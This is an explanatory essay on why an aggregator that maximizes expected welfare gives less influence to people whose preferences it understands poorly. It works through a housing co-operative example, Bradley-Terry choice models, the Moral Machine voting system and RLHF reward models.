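# How uncertainty about a person's preferences reduces their influence on decisions that maximize expected welfare

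## How an aggregator learns what people want and adds it up

An aggregator is a person, institution or AI system that chooses one option on behalf of several people. Utilitarians have long held that it should choose the option with the greatest total welfare. It has to estimate that welfare from what people say and do. It usually has much better evidence about some people than about others, and those it understands least tend to lose influence over the outcome.

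Suppose a housing co-operative of five households has money for one project this year, and its board must choose between a lift and new insulation. Two of the households have lived in the building for twenty years, have answered every survey the board sent, and clearly want insulation. The other three moved in last month. Each has ticked one box on one form, for the lift, and the board doesn't know how much to infer from a single tick.

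Choices of this kind now arise in software too. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) lists AI systems that moderate online communities, help people build consensus on contested public questions, and inform decisions about organ exchange, food donation and social services.

### Utility and the utility gap

Utility is a number that measures how well off a person is under an option. Suppose one of the new households has a utility of 54 with the lift and 50 with the insulation. Its utility gap, which is its utility with the lift minus its utility with the insulation, is +4. A household that preferred the insulation by the same margin would have a gap of −4.

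The board could add up the five utilities under A, do the same for B, and choose the project with the larger total. Adding up the five gaps gives the same answer. The board chooses the lift if the sum is positive and the insulation if it is negative. The starting level of 50 appears in both totals, so it cancels when they are compared.

A household with a gap of zero contributes nothing to the comparison because it counts as indifferent between the two options. The board still includes its welfare in both totals at full value. If an option C flooded the same household's flat and lowered its welfare from 50 to 5, the household would contribute a gap of 45 against C.

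### Prior, posterior and expected social welfare

The board doesn't know the gaps, but it can put probabilities on them. The computer scientist Boutilier describes the method for programs that decide on a user's behalf. The program represents its uncertainty as a probability distribution over the utility functions the user might have, works out each decision's expected utility under every function, and averages the results, weighted by each function's probability. Boutilier calls this average "expected expected utility".

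The board's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence about a household. Suppose, for simplicity, that each household's gap is equally likely to be +4 or −4 under the prior. The posterior is the set of probabilities the board assigns after seeing the evidence. For each of the two long-standing households, years of surveys leave the board 95% sure that the gap is −4. For each newcomer, the single tick leaves it 60% sure that the gap is +4.

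Expected social welfare is the sum of everyone's utilities, averaged over the posterior. To choose between two options, the board only needs each person's expected difference in utility between them. A newcomer's is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8, and a long-standing household's is 0.05 × 4 − 0.95 × 4 = −3.6. These invented figures give the following sum:

| Households | Number | Chance that the lift is better for them | Expected gap, each | Expected gap, together |
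|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing | 2 | 5% | −3.6 | −7.2 |
| New | 3 | 60% | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| All | 5 | | | −4.8 |

The board installs insulation. Now suppose that all three newcomers wanted the lift, each with a gap of +4, and that the other two wanted insulation, each with a gap of −4. The true sum is +4, so the lift was the better project. The board made no error of reasoning by the usual standard. As the philosophical introduction *Decision Theory* states it, someone unsure of the facts should judge how probable each possibility is and pick the option with the greatest expected benefit.

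Three of the five households lost here, so this procedure differs from a majority vote. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, studies a planner who knows how well off people are under an existing policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and what share of them would vote for a new one. The votes confine average welfare under the new policy to a range that always includes current welfare, so they can't settle which policy is better on their own. A planner with a prior can still choose by comparing expected averages. If the planner's best estimate is the midpoint of the range, it equals half of current welfare plus half of the vote share. With current welfare at 0.7 and 60% in favour of the change, the estimate is 0.65, and the planner keeps the old policy even though a clear majority prefers the new one. People at 0.7 can gain at most 0.3 but lose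 up to 0.7, and a count of votes ignores this difference.

### From answers to probabilities

Figures like 95% and 60% have to come from somewhere, and what supplies them is a model of how people answer questions. If people always picked the option that was better for them, a single tick would settle the sign of a household's gap. But people misread forms, get tired and change their minds, so the usual model makes choice a matter of probability:

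probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably a person picks the option with the higher utility. At β = 0 the formula gives one half whatever the gap, and the answer is a coin toss. As β grows, the person picks the better option almost every time. For a household with a gap of +4, a β of 0.1 gives a 60% chance of ticking the lift, 0.5 gives 88%, and 2 gives more than 99.9%. The size of the gap matters as well: at β = 0.5 a household with a gap of only +1 ticks the lift 62% of the time. Freedman concedes that the formula misses a good deal about how people decide, but credits it with capturing this one regularity, that mistakes are likelier when the options are close. (It follows that answers by themselves reveal β multiplied by the gap, and not either of them separately.)

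The board can now use the formula in reverse to infer what a household wants from its answers. Suppose that β is 0.1. A household that wants the lift then ticks it 60% of the time, and one that wants insulation ticks the lift 40% of the time. The board started from even odds, so after one tick for the lift it should be 60% confident that the household wants the lift. A second tick for the lift would raise that to 69%. A surplus of seven answers on one side raises the board's confidence to 94%, which is roughly its confidence about the long-standing households, who differ from the newcomers only in the length of their record. Statisticians measure the strength of such a record by its reliability, which is the share of the prior variance in the gap that the evidence removes.

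Statisticians know the formula as the Bradley-Terry model, and the main alternative is the Thurstone-Mosteller model. Both fit the same account of choice, in which each option has a real value to the person, random noise disturbs those values at the moment of choice, and the person takes whichever option then looks better. Bradley-Terry gives the difference between the two noisy values a logistic distribution, while Thurstone-Mosteller gives it a normal distribution (a bell curve). *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes the resulting estimates as nearly identical, and *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) likewise finds very little practical difference.

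Developers of language models use the Bradley-Terry formula to learn from people who compare pairs of answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey of this practice, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that such comparisons can reveal only differences in utility, because adding the same amount to the utility of both options leaves every choice probability unchanged. This doesn't matter for the board, which needs only the differences.

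Other features of the model are less harmless. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z), a single number captures them, only the difference between the numbers matters, and each answer is independent of the next. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. Independence matters most for the board's arithmetic. If seven survey answers all came from one leading question that the board kept reprinting, they are much weaker evidence than seven independent answers, and 94% is far too high.

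### Comparing one person's gap with another's

Adding up gaps also assumes that a gap of 4 in one household is as large as a gap of 4 in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that a utilitarian sum needs a common unit, but the aggregator doesn't have to know whether one household is better off than another or where anybody's zero point lies. Adding 100 to both of a household's utilities leaves its gap unchanged. But multiplying one long-standing household's utilities by ten changes its expected gap from −3.6 to −36, which is enough to decide the matter on its own.

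Economists and philosophers dispute whether any such unit exists. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem founded the modern theory of collective choice, held that welfare comparisons are meaningful only within one person's own ranking of the options. On that view, the claim that "the lift matters more to them than the insulation does to us" is meaningless, and so is the board's table from the fourth column on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Arrow's restriction as plausible for elections, where ballots often contain only a ranking, but less compelling for a planner whose job is to evaluate welfare.

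How hard it is to compare different people's welfare depends on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, a common unit is hard to justify, because each person feels only their own. If it is the satisfaction of desires, an aggregator could put everyone on one scale by setting each person's favourite option at the top and least favourite at the bottom. But then a person content with cheap food scores the same as a person satisfied only by caviar, which is not obviously fair. If welfare consists of resources or other objective goods, the comparison is easier.

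Some fields adopt a convention for comparing people's gains. Health economists score health from 0 (dead) to 1 (perfect health) and treat a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 as worth the same as a rise from 0.6 to 0.8, so that they can add up gains. Manski simply assumes that people's utilities are comparable. Any claim about who gains or loses influence in a utilitarian sum depends on that assumption, because utilities can't be added without a common unit.

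### Why some preferences stay unclear

A person's preferences are poorly identified when the evidence is consistent with many different preferences, as it is for the three newcomers. This can happen because the aggregator asked too few questions, the answers were noisy, or the person has no settled preference.

Newcomers have answered too few questions, and how many would be enough depends on what the aggregator already knows. Freedman reports work in which ten comparisons were enough to fit a model of one person's preferences. That system had already learned a small set of patterns in how preferences vary from a large pool of other people, so it only had to work out where the new person fit among those patterns. An aggregator without that prior knowledge would need more comparisons.

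Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) studied noise in people's answers in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in several sessions within about two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognize them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Under the choice formula, a person who departs from their usual answer 6% of the time has a β × gap of about 2.8, and a person who departs from it 20% of the time has a β × gap of about 1.4. An aggregator that started from even odds would, after a single answer, be 94%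 confident that it knew the first person's usual answer and 80% confident that it knew the second's.

The same data suggest that noise doesn't fully explain the reversals. Keswani and colleagues found more reversals on pairs that a participant found hard, and among participants who weighed more of the patients' features or deliberated longer. Some of these people may not have formed a view yet, while others may have had a complicated view that they applied afresh each time. The researchers could not tell which from the choices alone. Models trained on one participant's answers got held-out answers wrong 16 percentage points more often, on average, for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both kept shifting than for people whose answers and rules both stayed steady.

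A person may also have no preference to form, because they can find two options incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone forced to choose between such options will look irrational to an AI assistant, because they may pick at random and reverse themselves the next time. People who compare answers for language-model developers are usually forced to choose in this way, with no option to say that they can't. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because the choice formula treats a long run of evenly split answers as indifference. The aggregator then grows more confident that the person finds the options equally good, which the person would deny.

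The co-operative's board gave welfare in the new flats the same weight as welfare in the old ones, but three out of five households barely affected its total. Can equal concern for everyone still leave some people with no influence on the decision?

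## Why averaging over possible utilities ends near indifference

It can, even when the aggregator makes no mistake. The argument for this has three premises and two conclusions:

1. The aggregator chooses the option with the greatest expected social welfare, and gives everyone's welfare the same moral weight.
2. Its prior is symmetric. Before it has any evidence about a person, it considers a gap of any size in favour of option A exactly as likely as the same gap in favour of option B.
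3. Its evidence about some people is weak.
4. From 2 and 3, the expected gaps of those people are close to zero.
5. From 1 and 4, those people add almost nothing to the sum, and the people whom the aggregator understands better decide the outcome.

The main objections attack different parts of it:

| Objection | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| The aggregator should give people equal influence, or guard against the worst outcome, instead of maximizing an expected total | Premise 1 |
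| The aggregator should leave the choice to the person concerned | Premise 1 |
| The aggregator knows something about people in general, so it shouldn't start from even odds | Premise 2 |
| Someone who answers erratically may barely care, and then a gap near zero is accurate | Premise 3 |
| The aggregator should ask more questions | Premise 3 |
| A person without influence can still have full moral weight | No premise: it accepts the conclusion and denies that this wrongs anyone |

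Researchers already use the objective that premise 1 describes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) judges methods of learning preferences by how well they serve a utilitarian planner, who wants the alternative with the highest average utility across society. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) estimates how much weight each stakeholder puts on each feature of an outcome, scales each stakeholder's vector of weights to the same length, and averages the vectors. Choosing by the average vector is equivalent to maximizing the stakeholders' total utility. This method satisfies premise 1 only in part because it uses one estimate per person instead of a posterior, and the scaling makes a stakeholder's vector as long as everyone else's even when the estimate is noisy.

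Averaging over one person's possible utilities requires a common unit, just as adding up different people's utilities does. Boutilier warns that decisions based on expected expected utility are sensitive to how the program represents each utility function. Suppose an aggregator thinks a household is equally likely to prefer the lift by 1 or the insulation by 1. The expected gap is zero. If the aggregator had multiplied the utilities in the second case by ten, the expected gap would be −4.5, although it would know nothing more about the household. Premise 2 therefore assumes that somebody has already put all of a person's possible utilities on one scale.

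On premise 3, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the comparisons people make in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reflect stable preferences to varying degrees, depending on the task, the content and the annotator, and that the field has no tools yet for working out how far a given comparison does so. Without such tools, an aggregator has to assume or estimate figures for people's reliability. The examples that follow use assumed figures.

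### One clear chooser against nine erratic ones

Suppose that each person's gap is either +1 or −1, with even prior odds, and that each person makes one choice. Under the choice formula, someone who prefers A picks A with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). As with the newcomers' ticks, p is also the aggregator's confidence that a person who picked A really prefers A. Their expected gap is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1 = tanh(β/2)

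where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 at β = 0 towards 1 as β grows.

A clear chooser with β = 3 picks the option they prefer 95% of the time, and one choice from them yields an expected gap of 0.905. An erratic chooser with β = 0.2 picks the option they prefer 55% of the time, and one choice from them yields an expected gap of 0.100. If the clear chooser picks A and nine erratic choosers all pick B, the sum is 0.905 for A against 0.897 for B, so the aggregator chooses A.

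The nine erratic choosers all chose B and still lost, so no set of answers from them could have changed the outcome. A tenth erratic chooser would raise the total for B to 0.997, enough to win, but only if all ten chose it. Over many such decisions with nine erratic choosers, the clear chooser gets the option they prefer 95% of the time, while each of the others gets theirs 50% of the time, the same as with a coin toss.

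The aggregator can choose A without any confidence that A is better. Given those ten answers, A and B each have the higher true total about 37% of the time, and they tie in the remaining 26%. The expected totals differ by less than 0.01. The example is uncomfortable because this small difference always favors the option the clear chooser prefers.

The example is also extreme. Its erratic choosers go against their own preference 45% of the time, whereas participants in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues contradicted an earlier answer about 20% of the time on the least stable pair. Someone who errs 20% of the time has an expected gap of 0.6 after one choice, so two such people outweigh the clear chooser. The clear chooser outweighs nine people only if their answers are barely better than random, or if the aggregator believes they are.

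An erratic chooser can make up for this with a longer record. Each choice of A multiplies the odds that the person prefers A by exp(β), and each choice of B divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between the number of A choices and B choices matters. If one option leads by k choices, the expected gap is tanh(kβ/2). An erratic chooser with β = 0.2 therefore needs a lead of 15 choices to reach a gap of 0.905, since tanh(15 × 0.2 / 2) ≈ 0.905.

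An erratic chooser picks the preferred option 55% of the time and the other one 45% of the time, so the preferred option's lead grows by only about a tenth of a choice with each answer. Reaching a lead of 15 therefore takes about 150 answers on average, and gives the erratic chooser the same influence the clear chooser had after one answer.

Barberà and Jackson (2003) arrived at the same weights in *On the Weights of Nations*, where they studied how much each country's vote should count in a union such as the European Union if the aim is to maximize its residents' total expected utility. Each country sends one representative, who votes yes or no. Their theorem assumes that preferences in different countries are independent and that a country's yes is as informative as its no. The best weight for a country is then the expected sum of its people's gaps, given how its representative voted.

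In a small example, a country has three inhabitants, each equally likely to favour either option by 1, and its representative follows the majority. A quarter of the time all three agree and the majority's option leads by 3. The rest of the time they split two to one and it leads by 1. The average lead is 1.5, so the country should get a weight of 1.5, while a country with one inhabitant gets 1. A representative who votes at random should get a weight of zero, whatever the population. The same theorem gives a weight of tanh(β/2) when the country is one person and the representative is that person's noisy choice.

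An aggregator that maximizes expected welfare therefore has to discount erratic choosers, because no other weighting of the same votes would produce more welfare on average. Barberà and Jackson stress that maximizing expected welfare is quite different from making people equally well off. In one of their example unions, two countries each contain a single block of like-minded voters and a third contains seven independent blocks. The best weights are 1, 1 and 2.186, so the third country always wins, and people in the other two do no better than if a coin toss had decided. Like the nine erratic choosers, they have a positive weight that is never large enough to change a result.

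### Preferences that come in degrees

Most preferences are stronger or weaker than a fixed ±1. Suppose instead that people's gaps follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a variance of 1. Each answer now gives the person's gap plus some random noise, as a rating might. If the aggregator averages a person's answers, the noise partly cancels, and its best estimate of the gap is

posterior mean = r × observed average, with r = 1 / (1 + noise variance / number of answers)

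Here r is the person's reliability, so a share 1 − r of the prior variance remains. Suppose the noise variance is 9 and the answers average +2 in favour of the lift:

| Number of answers | Reliability | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 81 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

This pull towards the prior average is called shrinkage, and statisticians use it because it makes estimates more accurate on the whole. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies it to people who score chatbot replies from 0 to 100. Some raters use the whole scale and others stay within a narrow band, so the method fits a separate slope and offset for each rater to convert a model's score into that rater's own scale. It then pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the population average, keeping a share τ²/(τ² + V) of the rater's own estimate, where τ² measures how much raters truly differ and V measures the sampling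 error in one rater's estimate. With τ² = 1 and V equal to the noise variance divided by the number of answers, this share equals r.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public collection of such scores. Fitting each rater separately reduced the error in predicting new scores by 7.0% compared with one fit for everybody, and adding shrinkage raised the improvement to 8.6%. Results varied with the underlying model, and in one training set-up, two of the three Llama models did worse with the method than without it. Raj shrinks estimates towards a population average rather than zero, which matters for aggregators whose priors are not symmetric. But the case for shrinkage is the same in both settings, because an aggregator that used every observed average unadjusted would overestimate the gaps of the people it knew least about.

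Raj also proves that, as long as every slope stays positive, his correction can change how strongly the model predicts a given rater will prefer one of two replies, but not which one. Similarly, when the prior average is zero, multiplying an observed average utility gap by r can't change its sign, so an aggregator choosing for one person alone would make the same choice at r = 0.1 as at r = 0.9. Low reliability reduces a person's influence only when the aggregator adds their gap to someone else's and the two have opposite signs.

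The cost can be worked out exactly. Imagine the aggregator making a great many decisions for the same group, with fresh gaps each time:

- A person's expected gap varies from one decision to the next, with variance r. The observed average has variance 1/r, and multiplying it by r multiplies its variance by r².
- If people's gaps and answers are independent, the sum of everyone's expected gaps has a variance equal to the sum of everyone's r. Call this total R.
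- The covariance between a person's true gap and that sum is also r, because the other people's contributions are unrelated to this person's preferences.
- The aggregator picks A when the sum is positive and B when it is negative. A person's gain is their true gap in the first case and minus their true gap in the second. For two normally distributed quantities with averages of zero, the average gain is √(2/π) times their covariance, divided by the standard deviation of the sum.

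This gives

expected gain = √(2/π) × r / √R

The average size of a gap, regardless of direction, is √(2/π), or about 0.80. A person would gain this much on average if they got their way every time. The aggregator chooses the option a person prefers with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r/√R)/π.

The formulas give these results for a few small groups:

| Group | Expected gain, each | How often each gets their way |
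|---|---|---|
| One person with r = 0.9, one with r = 0.1 | 0.72 and 0.08 | 86% and 53% |
| Two people with r = 0.5 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Two people with r = 0.9 | 0.54 | 73% |
| Two people with r = 0.1 | 0.18 | 57% |
| One person with r = 0.9, nine with r = 0.1 | 0.54 and 0.06 | 73% and 52% |

In the unequal pair, one person gains nine times as much as the other, although they care equally about the decision on average and the aggregator gives them equal moral weight. The person with r = 0.1 would gain more than twice as much if paired with someone whose preferences were equally uncertain (0.18 instead of 0.08). A person's influence therefore also depends on how well the aggregator understands everyone else.

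A person may even benefit when the aggregator knows less about other people's preferences. If the aggregator learns enough about the second person that both people have r = 0.9, the first person's expected gain falls from 0.72 to 0.54, although the two people's combined gain rises from 0.80 to 1.07.

The last row has the same structure as the vote that one clear chooser won against nine. Together the nine gain as much as the one, but each gains only a ninth as much. They keep a little influence, while the nine erratic choosers had none, because the answers take a different form. A single choice between A and B always moved an erratic chooser's expected gap by 0.1, which was never enough to change the result. When answers come in degrees, the well-understood person sometimes turns out to be nearly indifferent, and then the others can decide.

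The aggregator can compute an expected gap near zero even when it doubts that the person is indifferent. After one answer with r = 0.1, nine tenths of the prior variance remains, and the aggregator still thinks it quite likely that the person cares a good deal one way or the other. In the discrete example it is certain of this, because every erratic chooser has a gap of exactly +1 or −1. The expected gap is near zero because the positive and negative possibilities nearly cancel in the average.

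*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in whole populations. If researchers ask people to compare two options once, without asking how strongly they feel, an indifferent population and one split evenly between strong opposing views give the same result. A utilitarian total ranks a polarizing outcome and a broadly acceptable one equally when their utilities add up to the same amount. A more egalitarian rule, such as multiplying people's utilities together, would favor the broadly acceptable outcome, but applying it requires knowing which kind of population gave the answers. Anyone who objects to cancelling strong possibilities against each other has to give up premise 1, because taking an expected total involves cancelling them.

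### The same effect with rankings

The problem remains even if we share Arrow's doubts about comparing utilities and use only rankings. In *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences*, Procaccia and Shah (2016) study voters who are unsure how they rank several options, perhaps because they lack information or haven't had time to think. Each voter reports a probability distribution over rankings. A fully confident voter puts all the probability on one ranking, while a voter with no idea spreads it evenly over all of them.

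The aggregator has to turn these reports into one ranking for the group. It measures the distance between two rankings by Kendall tau, the number of pairs of options that they put in opposite orders. The rankings lift–insulation–garden and insulation–lift–garden have a distance of 1, because they disagree only about the lift and the insulation. The aggregator looks for the ranking with the smallest expected total distance from the voters' actual rankings. This calculation doesn't use utilities, but it does add up disagreements across people and count each one equally.

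Procaccia and Shah prove that the aggregator only needs to know how likely each voter is to prefer one option to the other in each pair, not the voters' full distributions. For each pair, the aggregator adds up the voters' probabilities in each direction, then picks the ranking that goes against the smallest total across all pairs. A voter with a uniform distribution is equally likely to prefer either option in every pair, so they add half the number of pairs to every ranking's total and can't affect which ranking has the smallest total.

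A voter's influence grows with confidence about their preference, as it does with utilities. Suppose one voter is 95% likely to prefer A, and nine voters are each 55% likely to prefer B. Using the unrounded figures from the earlier example, the probabilities for A add up to 5.004 and those for B to 4.996, so A wins by the same narrow margin as before. With only two options, minimizing expected distance is the same calculation as maximizing expected welfare with gaps of ±1.

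With three or more options, some voters can outweigh others even when all of them are equally noisy. Procaccia and Shah show this with the Mallows model, in which rankings become less likely the further they are from a voter's central ranking. In their example, three of five voters have central rankings that begin 1, 2, 3, and the other two have central rankings that begin 3, 1, 2. If everyone were certain, the group ranking would put option 2 above option 3, as the majority does, but when everyone is very unsure, the best group ranking puts 3 above 2.

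This happens because the two minority voters place these options two positions apart, while the three majority voters place them next to each other. Noise is less likely to reverse a preference when the options are further apart. At very high noise, the formulas in the proof imply that each minority voter has 5/3 as much influence on this pair as each majority voter. Since 2 × 5/3 is more than 3, the well-identified preferences of two people outweigh the poorly identified preferences of three.

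Procaccia and Shah show that an aggregator can choose badly if it ignores uncertainty and treats every stated ranking as certain, as most elections do. Suppose that about half the voters are certain of one ranking, and the rest are almost completely unsure but lean very slightly towards its exact reverse. If everyone has to submit a single ranking and the unsure group is slightly larger, the reversed ranking wins, and the certain voters get the opposite of what they want. The expected total distance from the voters' true rankings is then about three times the minimum possible. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions about the voters' uncertainty, the ratio can never exceed three.

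Typical losses are much smaller. Procaccia and Shah took rankings from five real datasets, including students' course choices, film ratings and sushi preferences. They had no data on how unsure the voters were, so they simulated uncertainty by giving each voter a random noise level. Ignoring this uncertainty increased the expected total distance by at most 1%. They also tried a measure that subtracts the disagreement no ranking could avoid, and on that measure the increase was often infinite. But the increase is infinite whenever the best ranking scores zero and the ranking that ignores uncertainty scores above zero, so it may reflect a very small loss. Discounting unsure voters therefore seems to change little when noise falls on people at random. The simulation did not test groups whose members share both an unusual preference and a high level of noise, and those groups have the most to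 lose from discounting.

Procaccia and Shah say that a voter with a uniform distribution has essentially no effect on their second measure, because that voter will be "equally happy with any social ranking". This is reasonable when the voter is the one who is uncertain, although in their model even that voter has an actual ranking and hasn't worked it out. It is much less reasonable for the three new households in the co-operative, who may know that they want the lift when only the board is unsure. The board's calculation takes the same form in both cases because it uses only a probability, regardless of who is uncertain.

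## Erratic choices and weak preferences look alike in the data

In the examples so far, the aggregator knew how reliable each person was, so it discounted erratic answers by the right amount. Usually, an aggregator has to infer people's reliability from the same answers it uses to infer their preferences, and those answers aren't enough to determine both.

The choice formula depends only on the product of β and the utility gap. Suppose one household in the co-operative badly wants the lift, with a gap of +5, but fills in forms carelessly, with a β of 0.2. Its neighbour only mildly prefers the lift, with a gap of +1, but fills in forms with care, with a β of 1. The product is 1 for both, so each household ticks the lift 73% of the time. If the board asks the same question twice, each has a 39% chance of contradicting itself. The two households are equally likely to produce any given series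 of ticks, so the board can't tell them apart however many forms it sends.

Asking a household about other projects doesn't help, because multiplying all its utilities by five and dividing its β by five leaves the probability of every choice between every pair of projects unchanged. From its answers we can infer the relative sizes of its own utility gaps, for example that it cares twice as much about the lift as about a bicycle shed. But we can measure those gaps only in units of the household's own noise, so we can't compare them with another household's, and a utilitarian sum requires that comparison.

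### An underestimate that more answers don't correct

The usual response is to assume that everyone is equally reliable. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), developers who train language models on human feedback typically fix β at one value for all annotators and all comparisons.

Suppose the board fixes β at 1 and surveys the careless household repeatedly. The table shows the range that would contain 95% of the board's estimates of the household's gap, and the corresponding range for a board that knew the household's β was 0.2. The true gap is +5.

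| Number of answers | Estimate if the board assumes β = 1 | Estimate if the board knows β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 to 1.44 | 2.8 to 7.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 4.8 to 5.2 |

Both boards become more certain as the answers come in, but the board that assumes β = 1 becomes certain of the wrong number.

Posterior averaging instead reduces influence because the board is unsure which option the household prefers, and more answers resolve that uncertainty. After 10,000 answers, the board knows that the careless household wants the lift, but it underestimates how much because it takes the household's mistakes as a sign of a weak preference. More answers don't correct this, since they contain mistakes at the same rate.

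The underestimate can reverse a decision. Suppose the only other household affected is careful, with a β of 1 and a gap of −2, and ticks the insulation 88% of the time. The lift is better in total, since 5 − 2 = +3. But the board estimates gaps of +1 and −2, which add up to −1, so it installs the insulation.

Choosing a different common value of β wouldn't help. If the board fixed it at 0.2, it would correctly estimate the careless household's gap at +5, but it would estimate the careful household's at −10 and still choose the insulation. With unlimited answers, each person's estimated gap is their true gap multiplied by their own β and divided by the common value. Changing the common value scales every estimate equally, so it doesn't change which total is larger. The board therefore decides exactly as if it knew everyone's true gaps and gave each person's welfare a moral weight in proportion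 to their β, which gives more influence to people who choose more consistently.

The board could instead treat β as unknown. Suppose it considers only two possibilities for the careless household, a β of 0.2 with a gap of +5 and a β of 1 with a gap of +1, and starts with even odds. Both possibilities predict the household's answers equally well, so even a million answers would leave the odds even and the expected gap at +3. How much the household counts then depends on what the board believed before it collected any answers.

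### The Moral Machine as an example

The design of an early system for automating moral choices included the assumption of equal noise. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used data from Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The data contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, called voters in the paper.

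The system works in three steps:

1. It describes each outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many men, doctors or dogs would die and whether they are crossing legally. A voter's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the system fits a separate list of weights (a vector) to each voter's answers.
2. It averages the vectors of all voters.
3. When a car faces a dilemma, it picks the outcome with the highest utility under the average vector.

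Noothigattu and colleagues fit the vectors with the Thurstone-Mosteller model, giving every outcome's utility a noise variance of 1/2 for every voter. The noise in the difference between two outcomes' utilities then has a variance of 1, so a voter picks an outcome with probability Φ(gap), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

In a hypothetical dilemma, two voters care equally about sparing the larger group, each with a gap of 1.5 in its favour. The steady voter has the amount of noise that the system assumes and spares the larger group 93% of the time. The erratic voter's noise has five times the standard deviation, so this voter spares the larger group only 62% of the time. Given enough comparisons, the system estimates a gap of 1.5 for the steady voter and 0.3 for the erratic one. All the erratic voter's estimated weights shrink by the same factor,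 so the vector has the right direction but a fifth of the right length, and it moves the average a fifth as far. Five such voters would balance one steady voter with the opposite view.

The paper describes no step that would undo this, such as scaling all vectors to the same length before averaging them. Its stated ideal is a summary that gives "equal importance to each voter", and every vector is indeed multiplied by the same number in the average. The researchers also prove that the plain average is the best single summary of the fitted utilities, but their proof takes the lengths of the fitted vectors as given.

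Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that visitors to the website may have answered without much information or thought, but they expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out when the system combines the voters' preferences. They are right if carelessness is unrelated to what people want. Erratic voters of every opinion then lose influence at the same rate, so the average vector becomes shorter but keeps its direction. It still ranks outcomes in the same order, and the car makes the same choices. But if the voters on one side of a question are more careless than those on the other, the average shifts towards the more consistent side, and adding more voters of the same kind doesn't correct the shift.

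The tests in the paper couldn't have revealed this problem. In a simulation with 20 voters and 10 features, the fitted vectors led to the same winner as the true ones 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time after 100. But every simulated voter had exactly the noise that the system assumes. With the real data, the average vector's choices matched the result of a vote among the fitted models in 98.2% of choices between two outcomes. Both relied on the same fitted vectors, so their agreement couldn't show whether the vectors' lengths were right. Checking how well each vector predicts its voter's other answers wouldn't help either, because a strong preference with careless answers and a weak preference with careful answers produce the same predictions.

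In the Moral Machine data, the average voter made only about 14 comparisons, but each voter's vector has 23 weights. With so few comparisons, the system can usually find weights that agree with every one of a voter's answers, even if the voter clicked carelessly. (It always can if the 14 comparisons are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others.) No set of weights then fits best, because doubling all the weights always makes the voter's answers more probable. The length of the vector therefore depends on when the software stops searching or on some penalty for large weights, and the paper describes neither. Inconsistent voters reliably get short vectors only when they make many more comparisons than there are weights. With 14 comparisons, the system often can't detect inconsistency, so the lengths of the actual vectors may be largely arbitrary.

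Noothigattu and colleagues point to two later projects that dealt better with the shortage of answers. One assumed that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers helped to estimate each person's weights. The other, on distributing donated food, collected more answers. Many of its participants answered as many as 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Both approaches help when there are few answers, but even a very long record of a person's choices doesn't distinguish carelessness from indifference.

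The researchers criticize a similar mistake in a kidney exchange system that another team developed in parallel with theirs. That system used choice probabilities as measures of social benefit. The researchers write that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it doesn't follow that the young patient's societal value is nine times as high. Their own system converts choice probabilities into utilities more carefully, through Φ, but the conversion is valid across voters only if all voters are equally noisy.

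*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) also uses the Moral Machine data, but fits one model to the answers from each country and has the models vote. Each model votes for its top choice, and the vote counts the same whether the model's weights are large or small, so a country doesn't lose influence to other countries because its respondents are erratic. However, a single model represents everyone who answered within a country, which raises the question of who has influence when many people's answers are pooled.

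### One reward model for everybody

Most language model developers pool their data in this way, fitting a single reward model (a program that scores responses) to all annotators' comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion.

With only two responses, A and B, the fitted reward favours A if A makes up more than half of the pooled answers. On average, each answer from an annotator adds to A's lead the probability that they pick A minus the probability that they pick B, which equals tanh(β × gap / 2). An annotator with a low β therefore has less influence than one with a high β who cares equally about the choice.

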